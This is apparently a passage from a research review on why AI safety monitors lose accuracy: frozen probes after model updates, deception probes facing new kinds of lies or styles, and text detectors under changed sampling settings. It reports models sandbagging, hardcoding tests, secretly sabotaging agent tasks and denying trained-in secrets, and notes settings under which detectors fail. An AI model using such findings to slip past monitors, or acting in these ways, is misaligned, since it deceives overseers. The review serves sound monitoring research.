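AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold, which a developer would normally leave unchanged along with the probe. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept both fixed. They set the threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts raised an alarm on the old model, then counted the alarms on the new one. They tested 16 updates between publicly released models and repeated two of the tests on a second dataset, for a total of 18 tests. The table shows seven of these.

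| Update | False-alarm rate, new ÷ old | Recall at the old threshold | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B (both base) | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first post-training stage | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
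| OLMo-2-7B, first to second post-training stage | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one, but AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. None of the 18 tests met Duan's criteria for a stale monitor (an AUROC drop of at least 0.05 or a final AUROC below 0.70). Prediction 5, that the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold can change sharply while AUROC still looks acceptable, therefore holds for these monitors.

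In the first Mistral test, the average false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At those rates, a service with a million harmless requests a day would get about 150,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. In the second Mistral test, the monitor raised hardly any false alarms but missed half of the harmful requests it used to catch.

Some of the smaller changes may be sampling error. A threshold set to flag 1% of 1,000 harmless prompts depends on about ten of them, so it misses its target somewhat even on the old model. For seven of the updates, Shire and Kim checked whether the error after the update clearly exceeded this sampling error. It did for only two updates at a 1% target, but for six at a 5% target.

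Most of the change in the false-alarm rate came from changes in the mean and spread of the harmless scores. Adjusting the old scores for both reproduced the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases, while adjusting for the mean alone did so in 46. The shift in the earlier worked example therefore explains only part of the change, because the scores also spread out or bunch together.

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral-7B themselves, with one adapter trained on general instructions and others on safety data. On a logarithmic scale, the safety adapters pushed the false-alarm rate more than five times as far from its target as the general one did. The direction of the shift helps to explain this. With every feature scaled to a standard deviation of about 1, 25 steps of training on one safety dataset moved the average harmless prompt by 51 units at about 88 degrees to the probe's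 direction, which put it about 2 units further along that direction, towards the harmful side. The general adapter moved the prompts by 29 units, almost none of it along the probe's direction. Every adapter did the most damage after 25 steps and less after 100 or 400.

### Why Duan's losses in AUROC were larger

Shire and Kim's adapters lowered AUROC by a median of only 0.009, compared with 0.037 for Duan's, and Shire and Kim don't explain the difference. The choice of layer probably matters. Shire and Kim, like Tsatsos, picked a layer where the monitor worked well on the old model, and they found losses of up to 0.11 at other layers.

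The position a probe reads may matter too. *Represented but misread* (2026), which examines how models represent the authorship of a text, tested probes on base models and their post-trained versions. Probes that read the text itself transferred well, losing at most 0.15 standard deviations of separation on average. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, even probes trained and tested on the same version found less of the information after post-training in four of six model families, on at least one collection of texts.

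Duan's probes used activations from the last position, while Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens and Shire and Kim averaged over the whole prompt or user message. When Shire and Kim switched to the last position, the first stage of OLMo-2's post-training lowered AUROC by 0.048 instead of raising it slightly. They also chose a new layer for that test, so the position may not be the only cause.

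In 12 cells, Duan tried probes that read the model's response, and their AUROC fell by 0.082, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. This comparison is the more worrying one for a deception monitor, because a lie appears only in the response, whereas a monitor can recognise a harmful request from the prompt alone.

### Reinforcement learning and deception probes

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of supplying examples to copy. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that three or four checkpoints trained this way barely differed from their base models, and the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos draws no general conclusion because these models changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

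Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a version of OLMo-3 through a longer run of reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Each prompt assigned tasks to several names, and their probe read from the activations which task belonged to a given name, so it did not test for misbehaviour. The accuracy of a frozen probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe retrained at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. Retraining therefore recovered only about half of the loss, far less than in Duan's experiment. Another retrained probe in the same study showed no clear trend, so it is uncertain whether reinforcement learning removed any information.

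Text monitors can also lose accuracy during this kind of training. In a small test in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), reinforcement learning that encouraged cheating on the reward cut a text monitor's detection rate from 75% to 25% on OLMo, but the rate stayed between 88% and 94% on GPT-OSS.

There is less evidence on deception probes, and it is harder to interpret. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which probes' mean AUROC on unfamiliar tasks fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning, although the training had never penalised the model for setting off the probe. A score below 0.5 suggests that the model has learned to hide the truth, but Jayabahu shows that it can also result from how researchers train the probe.

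In Jayabahu's game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit (0 or 1), which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Reinforcement learning taught Gemma-2-9B to lie to the rival every time. A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't distinguish "the bit is 1" from "the right answer to give is 1", because the two always match in those conversations. They are opposites in conversations with rivals, where the probe's AUROC for the true bit was 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. It had about twice as many examples and may simply have read a copy of the bit from the prompt, but the activations clearly still contained the true bit.

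Jayabahu fitted these probes to the trained model, so the game doesn't test a stale monitor, but it does affect how researchers should measure regret. A probe retrained only on honest answers from the new checkpoint could classify other honest answers perfectly and still fail on lies, which would make the old probe's regret look too small. Jayabahu found such a case without changing the model's weights. With one system prompt, a retrained probe and a frozen one both classified the honest answers perfectly, but on the deceptive answers the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one scored 0.986.

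### From one checkpoint to the next

Most of the damage seems to occur in the first stage of post-training. In the OLMo-2 tests, the first stage multiplied false alarms by almost six, and the next two changed them by about 5% each. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in the direction of a probe that detects whether a model recognises a test. The directions were nearly identical across three post-trained versions of OLMo, with cosines of at least 0.998, but differed from the base model's direction by about 44 degrees in the 7-billion-parameter model and 34 degrees in the 32-billion-parameter one. Shire and Kim also describe a concurrent study of OLMo-3 and Qwen3-4B that compared frozen probes with probes retrained at each stage. Most of the gap between them was already present after the first stage.

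These results fit prediction 3, that updates of a similar kind do less damage, but they don't really test it. The later stages may do little harm because they change the model less, not because the training is similar. A proper test would train a monitor on one fine-tuned model and compare how much performance it loses on related and unrelated ones. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) comes closest to this design. It trained its monitor on data from one harmless adapter and one adapter trained entirely on examples of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). The test adapters were trained on mixtures with 5% to 90% of such examples. These mixtures all lie between the two training adapters, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence about an unrelated update.

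It is also unclear how to measure similarity. Tsatsos found no clear relation between the angle of rotation and the change in AUROC. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B scored at least 0.993 at every layer on a standard measure of similarity between activations, where 1 means identical, yet the false-alarm rate tripled. Prediction 3 therefore remains open.

The first part of Prediction 1, that losses would be uneven, is well supported. The same update can ruin one monitor and spare another, and the same kind of monitor can survive one update and fail after the next. The second part, that losses would be asymmetric, has been tested much less, because most researchers train monitors on the older model and test them on the newer one. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous study that tried several checkpoints as the training source. According to its title, probes trained on the base model best withstand later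 training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports the opposite asymmetry for "refusal directions", which can make a model refuse when added to its activations. A direction taken from a chat model also works on its base model, but one taken from the base model works poorly on the chat model. That experiment steers the model's behaviour instead of detecting anything, so it doesn't contradict the result for probes.

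### Forecasting the damage

Since losses are so uneven, a developer with many monitors would want to know which ones to recheck first. Duan tried to predict each cell's change in AUROC from information available before anyone tests the updated model. This included the type of update, the monitor, the layer, the probe's accuracy on the base model, and geometric features such as the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations.

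A simple table of averages already predicts much of the damage, because fine-tuning does more harm than quantization and the personal-data monitor is fragile. Duan therefore compared the learned predictors with eight such tables, using the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes. This correlation is 1 if the predicted order is exactly right and 0 if there is no relation. Duan required the learned predictors to beat the best table by 0.05.

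| Left out of the predictor's training data | Best table of averages | Best learned predictor | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | +0.092 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 | +0.053 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | +0.026 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | +0.136 |

The learned predictors exceeded the margin in three of the four tests. A developer who could recheck only 30% of the cells would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops by using the predictors' forecasts than by using the best table.

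The largest margin may overstate the learned predictors' advantage. When Duan left out the LoRA family, the training data still contained merged versions of the same adapters, whose results were almost identical. The learned predictors could use these results because, unlike the tables of averages, they took each adapter's purpose into account. The test that left out one update at a time has the same problem.

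Leaving out a whole model avoids this problem, but the predictor missed the required margin in that test. The study included only two models, so the predictor had just one to learn from, and a larger collection might give a better result. For now, the forecast is least reliable for a developer who moves to a different model. Duan recommends using it to decide which monitors to retest first, not to replace retesting.

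## What happens when the model deceives in a new way?

The AI-monitoring counterpart of stego-scheme mismatch is a kind of misbehaviour that the monitor's training examples don't cover. For example, a monitor trained on false statements about geography may later have to catch a model that conceals an illegal trade or deliberately fails a test. A model update can cause this, but so can a new task or prompt, even if the weights stay the same. In most of the experiments below, the researchers either kept the model fixed or trained a new monitor for each model, so the drop in performance doesn't come from using a monitor trained on a different model.

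### How researchers train a deception probe

Much of this work builds on a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the probe is trained. The researchers take simple factual statements and present each one to the model twice, as if it were the model's own answer, changing only the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation). The first prompt is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world." The second asks for a deceptive person instead. The researchers record the activations at every token of the answer except the last five, and fit a linear classifier to predict from them which prompt the model received.

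They leave out the last tokens so that the probe can't just learn to tell true statements from false ones. A statement cut off at "The blue whale is the" is not yet true or false, and only the instruction distinguishes the two cases. To score a new answer, they average the probe's scores over its tokens.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on more realistic deception. In one test, the model acts as a stock trader who has used an illegal tip and has to account for the trade. In another, it sandbags, or deliberately does badly on a test. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on datasets such as these. They also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but that figure was too high. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) could reproduce it only by copying an apparent error in the published code, which set the threshold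 from the scores of single tokens instead of whole answers. With the error corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers on a role-playing dataset.

### From one kind of lie to another

Natarajan and colleagues trained the same sort of probe on a smaller model, Gemma-2-9B, and tested it on ten datasets with different kinds of deception. Some came from Liars' Bench, a collection that Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025. Others came from MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict its own beliefs. Natarajan and colleagues also wrote pairs of system prompts for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and trained a probe with each pair. The table compares the generic probe with the specific probe that did best on each dataset.

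| Dataset | Generic probe (AUROC) | Best specific probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Liars' Bench, convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

Probes trained on part of the same dataset they were tested on scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Most of the generic probe's shortfall is therefore regret, although a probe trained and tested on one dataset may also benefit from quirks in how researchers built that dataset.

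The scores in the last column are too high, because Natarajan and colleagues used the test labels to pick the best probe for each dataset. When they chose a single probe using separate examples, it averaged only 0.721. They also generated fresh examples of all 16 kinds of deception to test whether knowing the kind in advance is enough to choose a good probe. The probe for the matching kind beat the generic one in 12 of the 16 cases but was among the three best probes in only eight.

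On the known-facts dataset, the generic probe did worse than guessing. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe treats honesty as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie. In one MASK conversation, for example, the system prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answers truthfully, and the probe flags the answer.

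Liars' Bench also includes lies that no prompt asks for. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes two of these settings. In one, the user states a harmful purpose and the model denies knowing the answer. In the other, the model chooses a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. According to Cooney and colleagues, Kretschmar and colleagues found that the Apollo probe and another leading detector performed close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings. Faulty labels may partly explain these results. When Cooney and colleagues had a model relabel one harmful-purpose setting, its labels differed from the originals for 13% of the answers labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies.

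A change of subject matter harms a probe's performance much less than a change in the kind of lie. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to separate true from false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own type and transferred well to the other four. But the probes failed on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To collect these lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated each question as a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie.

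A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, including the sycophantic lies. A single direction can therefore detect all these kinds of lie, but the probe had seen every kind in training. Steganalysis detectors trained on a mix of sources also worked best on the sources in that mix.

Ying and colleagues found a measure that accounts for nearly all the differences in transfer. Let *w*ₐ be the direction of the old probe, *w*ᵦ the direction of a probe trained on the new kind of lie, and Σ the covariance matrix of the new activations. The measure is

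(*w*ₐᵀ Σ *w*ᵦ) / √((*w*ₐᵀ Σ *w*ₐ)(*w*ᵦᵀ Σ *w*ᵦ)).

The measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, while the ordinary cosine of the angle between the two directions explained 56%. The close fit is not very surprising, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data. If the new probe is nearly always right, an old probe whose scores closely track the new probe's must be mostly right too. A developer can't use the measure as an early warning, since training the new probe requires labelled examples of the new kind of lie. The chordal distance that steganalysts use to compare sources doesn't require such labels.

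An update can also increase the difference between two kinds of lie. Probes trained on true and false statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues trained separate probes for each version, so reusing old probes didn't cause the drop.

### Lies that come from training

Most of these datasets use a prompt to make the model lie. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, wanted to know whether detectors also work on lies that a model has learned in training. They fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to have secrets and deny them when asked. One model, for example, tailors its answers to a female user but says that it doesn't know the user's gender. The models discuss their secrets in their written reasoning, which is some evidence that the denials are lies.

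They trained new detectors for each model and measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall (the share of lies caught) and the share of honest answers that the detector passes. Guessing gives 0.5. The Apollo probe's median fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the trained ones. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the scores still carried some information that was lost at the chosen threshold. If the probe still flagged 1% of honest answers, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean that it caught only about 5% of lies.

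These models differ from the prompted ones in both their weights and the kind of lie they tell. To separate the two, Cooney and colleagues put the secret about the user's gender into a system prompt and left the weights unchanged. The Apollo probe was again no better than guessing, so the new kind of lie was enough to make it fail. A second probe, which reads the activations as the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied, had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted secret. Its accuracy dropped only when the secret came from training, which suggests that the fine-tuning caused the drop.

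### Is off-policy training data to blame?

The Apollo recipe uses off-policy examples, which are answers that the monitored model didn't write. On-policy examples are texts that the model generated itself. A model may process somebody else's lie differently from its own, so a probe trained on off-policy lies could learn the wrong features. In steganalysis terms, off-policy training causes a source mismatch, which on-policy training should remove.

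*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested this explanation by collecting lies from the models themselves. The researchers asked a model a question in a neutral setting, asked it again under pressure and looked for answers that contradicted the first. In one setting, the prompt warned a chess-playing model that it would be shut down if its rating rose too high. In another, a star marked a wrong answer, and the model chose it but gave an unrelated reason. The 12 settings produced about 200,000 labelled examples.

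Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 family to judge whether a transcript contained a lie, training on half of the kinds of lie and testing on the rest. Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the familiar kinds. On the held-out kinds, it reached only about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the same models without fine-tuning. Detectors trained on other lies almost never detected sandbagging. But training on one type of false claim of inability transferred well to the chess test, which also involves feigned inability, so they think the detectors learned surface features.

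On-policy data therefore doesn't solve the problem of new kinds of lies. Off-policy data can't be the only cause of that problem, but it may still do some harm, especially to probes, which this study didn't test because it used detectors that read text.

Incorrect labels are another possible cause. About a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5 rechecked the candidates with fuller information. Hopkins and colleagues also doubt that all the remaining examples labelled as lies are lies. A model playing a company spokesperson may take on different beliefs along with the role, and a model that followed the star may be unable to tell that the star influenced its choice. A detector trained on such examples could learn to recognise role-play or a particular answer pattern rather than lies.

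### Changes of style

A probe can also fail when the model tells the same kind of lie in a different style. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) studied this with four Gemma 3 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. System prompts told each model to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, and the probes separated the honest answers from the false ones almost perfectly. Kumar then had the models answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, Shakespeare, a child and a robot. Next, Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested the new probe on the other four. The table gives the results for the two models that went through both steps.

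| Model | Neutral style (AUROC) | Eight styles, neutral training | Four unseen styles, varied training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 0.998 | 0.759 | 0.979 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 1.000 | 0.485 | 0.983 |

On the larger model, a change in style alone lowered the probe's performance from perfect to chance. The instruction to lie stayed the same, so this failure is closer to cover-source mismatch than to a new kind of deception. Training on a mix of styles fixed it, and the probe also worked on styles outside the mix, which is a better result than many in steganalysis. However, the same researcher wrote all the style prompts for the same kind of question, so the styles may be more alike than those of real users.

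Style-varied training also gives little evidence about how probes handle new kinds of deception. Kumar transferred probes between factual lies, role-play and MASK, and found large losses in performance. Moving a probe to the layer that worked best for the new dataset made the results slightly worse. Between 29% and 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers in the factual dataset were correct, because the models sometimes failed to lie when told to. The probes still separated these answers from honest ones, so they were probably detecting the instruction to deceive rather than the lie.

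These results support part of prediction 2, that changes in how a model produces its outputs harm monitors more than changes of topic. Style drastically affected Kumar's probes, while the probes of Ying and colleagues transferred well between unrelated subjects. Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of settings, and found that the choice of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC and the choice of training facts only 2.5%, though those shares partly reflect how widely they varied each setting. But none of these studies compared a new checkpoint on old topics with an old checkpoint on new topics, so the part of the prediction about model updates remains untested. The prediction also omitted new kinds of lie, which may have the largest effect. A new kind of lie often lowered AUROC by 0.2 to 0.4, while most of the model updates in the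 previous section lowered it by well under 0.1, although those tests mainly used monitors for harmful requests.

Prediction 4, that high accuracy on one source is a poor guide to accuracy on the next, holds up well when the style or kind of deception changes. All of Kumar's probes started with scores of 0.998 or higher, and the one with the best score did worst in new styles. The detectors of Hopkins and colleagues and the probes of Ying and colleagues also did very well on familiar data but poorly on unfamiliar lies. For model updates, the evidence is still Duan's four monitors, whose results went against the prediction.

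### Choosing which directions to use

If a probe fails because it relies on superficial features, it might do better with fewer features. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe on role-playing lies and tested it on insider trading and sandbagging. To select features, they found the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most (the top principal components). A language model looked at the training examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, described the difference between them and rated how likely that difference was to matter in other settings. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that received the top rating twice and trained a new probe on those alone.

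| Test set | All features (AUROC) | Components chosen by the language model | Components chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report to a manager | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The selected components closed 78% of the gap to the last column on insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging. Choosing the components used in the last column takes labelled examples of the new kind of deception, so a developer couldn't use that method when the deception is new, but the results do show that a small set of directions would have worked. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily helped little, which fits the trade-off in steganalysis between sensitivity and robustness.

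A third test, in which the model has to confirm its account of the trade, was uninformative because the original probe already scored 0.874. The study also covers only one model and one training dataset, so the 78% may not hold for others.

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, found useful directions in another way. They had two small Llama models answer questions as deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and as honest ones, such as a fact-checker. They averaged the activations for each character and used the three main directions in which these averages differed. Probes restricted to these directions transferred better between most pairs of five deception datasets, three of them from Liars' Bench. Transfer improved most where it had been weakest, and got worse between some pairs where it had already been good.

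### Varied training and the evidence on sabotage

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, achieved much better transfer with a larger and more varied training set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples. They count a transcript as deceptive if the model's last answer contradicts something established earlier in the conversation. In many transcripts, the user asks a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the model answers truthfully or falsely. Nearly all the text is off-policy for the models they monitored.

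The researchers tested the probes on AI agents, which use software tools to complete tasks in many steps. In some runs, a system prompt also gave the agent a harmful side task to carry out in secret. After each step, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for. They compared the probe's score for the answer "no" with its score for "yes". The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, two collections of such tasks. The strongest text monitors given only the agents' actions had AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.976.

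These probes were trained on simple conversations but also worked on long runs of computer tasks. This is the best evidence so far that training on enough kinds of lies can enable a probe to detect an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour. It also weakens the case against off-policy data. Accuracy on SHADE-Arena was still rising when the training set reached its full size of about 153,000 examples. The type of probe also mattered on Kimi K3, the largest model, where the ensemble of linear probes scored 0.89 and the two more complex probes that combine many layers and tokens scored 0.98.

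By contrast, Hopkins and colleagues found that combining datasets did not improve detection of unfamiliar lies. They trained on about 5,000 examples at a time and had trouble trusting their labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1% of their own labels are wrong, since it is easier to spot a contradiction within a transcript than to establish what a model believes. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, as could the difference in method, since one study trained probes and the other fine-tuned language models.

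The evidence on sabotage is limited. The agents sabotaged their tasks because a prompt told them to, and an agent that does so for its own reasons might have different activations. A probe could in principle detect the instruction instead of the sabotage. Hollinsworth and colleagues partly guarded against this by counting the steps before the side task began as harmless, although the agent had already received the instruction. They set the thresholds for their recall figures on the test data, and they chose a more specific question for BashArena because broader ones caused false alarms in long runs, so the results don't show how many false alarms a probe would raise in real use. They also trained separate probes for each model, so the results don't show how well a sabotage probe works after the model is updated.

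### When the model may not regard its behaviour as deceptive

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested new probes on seven of the secret-keeping models that Cooney and colleagues had built. The probes' AUROC was above 0.90 on four, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with secrets about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately fails mathematics questions. Asking the model whether it had been truthful and comparing the probabilities of the two answers worked, on average, about as well as the probes.

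Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe may have failed on the mathematics model because this model doesn't necessarily believe, when asked, that it fails on purpose. When they included an example of the behaviour in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93. They found a similar effect in a model they had trained to steer paying customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to behave normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials with paying customers, at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 2% of the same denials with free users. The model may in some sense "believe" the denial with free users but not with paying customers.

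Ordinary training may be able to change such beliefs. For example, in the experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues, a general deception probe's AUROC fell from 0.991 to 0.376 after reinforcement learning. *The Probe Went Silent* (bigsnarfdude, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's account of that work, explains that the training rewarded short programs. The model learned to hardcode, which means writing the expected test results into the program instead of solving the problem. A probe trained specifically on deception in coding stayed at 1.000, so the model's activations still differed between hardcoded and honest programs.

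According to bigsnarfdude, between 45% and 65% of the trained models answered that hardcoding was acceptable, compared with 10% to 40% before training. This makes it plausible, though not certain, that the general probe stopped flagging the behaviour because the model no longer represented it as deceptive. A model's answers about hardcoding may not match its internal representations, and Jayabahu's secret-bit game showed that the choice of a probe's training examples can also produce an AUROC below 0.5.

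If the explanation is right, the general probe might still be an accurate lie detector, since a model that sees nothing wrong with hardcoding isn't lying when it presents the program as a proper solution. But the developer would want to know that the program doesn't work, and a probe for hardcoding would reveal this only if the developer had thought to train one.

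## How do new models and sampling settings affect detectors that read text?

A developer can change a model's answers without changing its weights. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a number called a logit. Software converts the logits into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. Several settings let the developer alter these probabilities before the draw.

The best-known sampling setting is temperature, *T*, which divides every logit. The probability of token *i* is then proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*), where *z*ᵢ is its logit. If three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1, and 0.87, 0.12 and 0.016 at 0.5. The lower temperature reduces the third token's probability by a factor of nearly six.

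Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With *p* = 0.9, the first two tokens in the example reach 0.91, so the third can never appear. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most likely tokens. A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared, usually by dividing the positive ones by a number such as 1.2. Even a small penalty can matter because real logits are often large. For example, a penalty of 1.05 lowers a logit of 20 to about 19, which makes the token 2.6 times less likely relative to the others.

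Sampling settings can make a monitor less useful even if they don't affect its scores. Suppose the third token begins a misbehaving answer, the other two begin harmless ones, and a monitor catches half of the misbehaviour and flags 1% of the harmless answers. At a temperature of 1, 83% of its alarms are real. At 0.5, only 45% are, because the lower temperature makes misbehaviour much rarer.

### Which monitors sampling can affect

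A probe that reads the last token of the prompt produces its score before any output tokens are sampled. Duan's probes, for example, would therefore give the same scores at any temperature. Temperature can still affect the scores in a long conversation or an agent's run, where the prompt contains the model's earlier answers.

Changing the sampling settings can affect text classifiers and probes that read the response, including most deception probes. The model's weights stay the same, so a given text still produces the same activations and the same score, and only the mix of texts changes. This is close to pure covariate shift and should do less harm than fine-tuning, which can also rotate the signal's direction in activation space.

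### Machine-written text as a stand-in

The best measurements of how new models and sampling settings affect text detectors come from the task of telling machine-written text from human writing. This task is only a stand-in for detecting misbehaviour, but it is informative because the labels are certain and researchers can generate as many examples as they like from any model, which they can't do for deception.

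Machine-text detectors differ from misbehaviour monitors in two important ways. They often rely on faint statistical patterns instead of meaning, so they may lose more performance when the model changes than a misbehaviour monitor would. A new model also changes only the machine-written texts. The human texts stay the same, and so does the false-alarm rate, so these experiments can show a fall in recall but not the jump in false alarms that Shire and Kim found.

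Detectors have struggled with changes in sampling method since the field began. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) trained a separate classifier on GPT-2 text from each of three sampling methods, and found that the classifiers generalised poorly from one method to another. Top-k sampling was the most obvious because up to 80% of its tokens came from the 500 most common ones. In human text and text from the other two methods, it took at least the 1,100 most common tokens to reach that share.

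In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built a much larger benchmark, with 11 models and 12 detectors. They generated text either by always taking the most likely token or by sampling at random, and repeated both with a repetition penalty of 1.2 where the model allowed it. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of human texts. The penalty lowered accuracy by up to 38 percentage points. On news articles, a detector called Binoculars caught every text that GPT-4 had written without random sampling, but only 0.1% of those that Mistral had written with random sampling and the penalty. That is below the 5% rate for human texts, so the Mistral texts must have scored as more human than the human ones.

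### Thirty-seven sampling settings

That comparison changes the model as well as the settings. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) kept the model fixed in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*. They had Llama-3.2-3B answer the prompts for 2,000 human texts under each of 37 settings.

Two of the detectors, Binoculars and FastDetectGPT, need no training. Binoculars measures how surprising the text is to a language model, then divides by how surprising a closely related model's predictions are to that same model. The ratio is normally higher for human writing. The table includes each setting's perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is. The human texts had a perplexity of 14.

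| Setting | Perplexity | Binoculars (AUROC) | FastDetectGPT (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 4 | 0.992 | 0.942 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 10 | 0.973 | 0.890 |
| Top-k 100 | 11 | 0.919 | 0.842 |
| Top-k 1,000 | 74 | 0.636 | 0.756 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 108 | 0.071 | 0.444 |
| Repetition penalty 1.25 | 621 | 0.016 | 0.517 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 612 | 0.020 | 0.369 |

Dubois and colleagues somewhat overstate the effect of the repetition penalty when they conclude that it alone can take a detector from near-perfect AUROC to complete failure. The near-perfect scores come from low temperatures and from sampling that excludes unlikely tokens, while the penalised texts appear to have had neither restriction. Binoculars' AUROC was already down to 0.636 at top-k 1,000, which excludes very little. The comparison in *RAID* isolates the penalty better, and the loss there was large but not total.

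The two detectors also failed differently. Binoculars' AUROC near 0 means that it still separated human and machine text almost perfectly, but with the scores reversed, because the machine text had become more surprising than human writing. Dubois and colleagues note that a second threshold, for unusually high scores, would fix this. FastDetectGPT, with an AUROC of 0.444, lost most of its ability to tell human from penalised text, since its scores for the two overlapped almost completely.

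Much of the text that escaped detection was also poor. Llama produced nonsense at temperatures above 1, and a developer would be unlikely to deploy it with those settings. At more ordinary settings, such as top-p 0.9, both detectors still worked fairly well.

Dubois and colleagues also trained classifiers on text from each group of settings. The classifier trained on temperatures below 1 was 95% accurate on similar text and at least 91% accurate on top-p and top-k text, but only 68% accurate on penalised text, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier trained on unmodified sampling was 99% accurate on penalised text, but one trained on penalised text was only 70% accurate on unmodified sampling. A classifier trained on a mixture of all the settings was at least 95% accurate on each of them. Its average accuracy fell to 72% when Dubois and colleagues replaced the human-written BBC news articles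 in the test set with news from another collection.

### Twenty-three model versions

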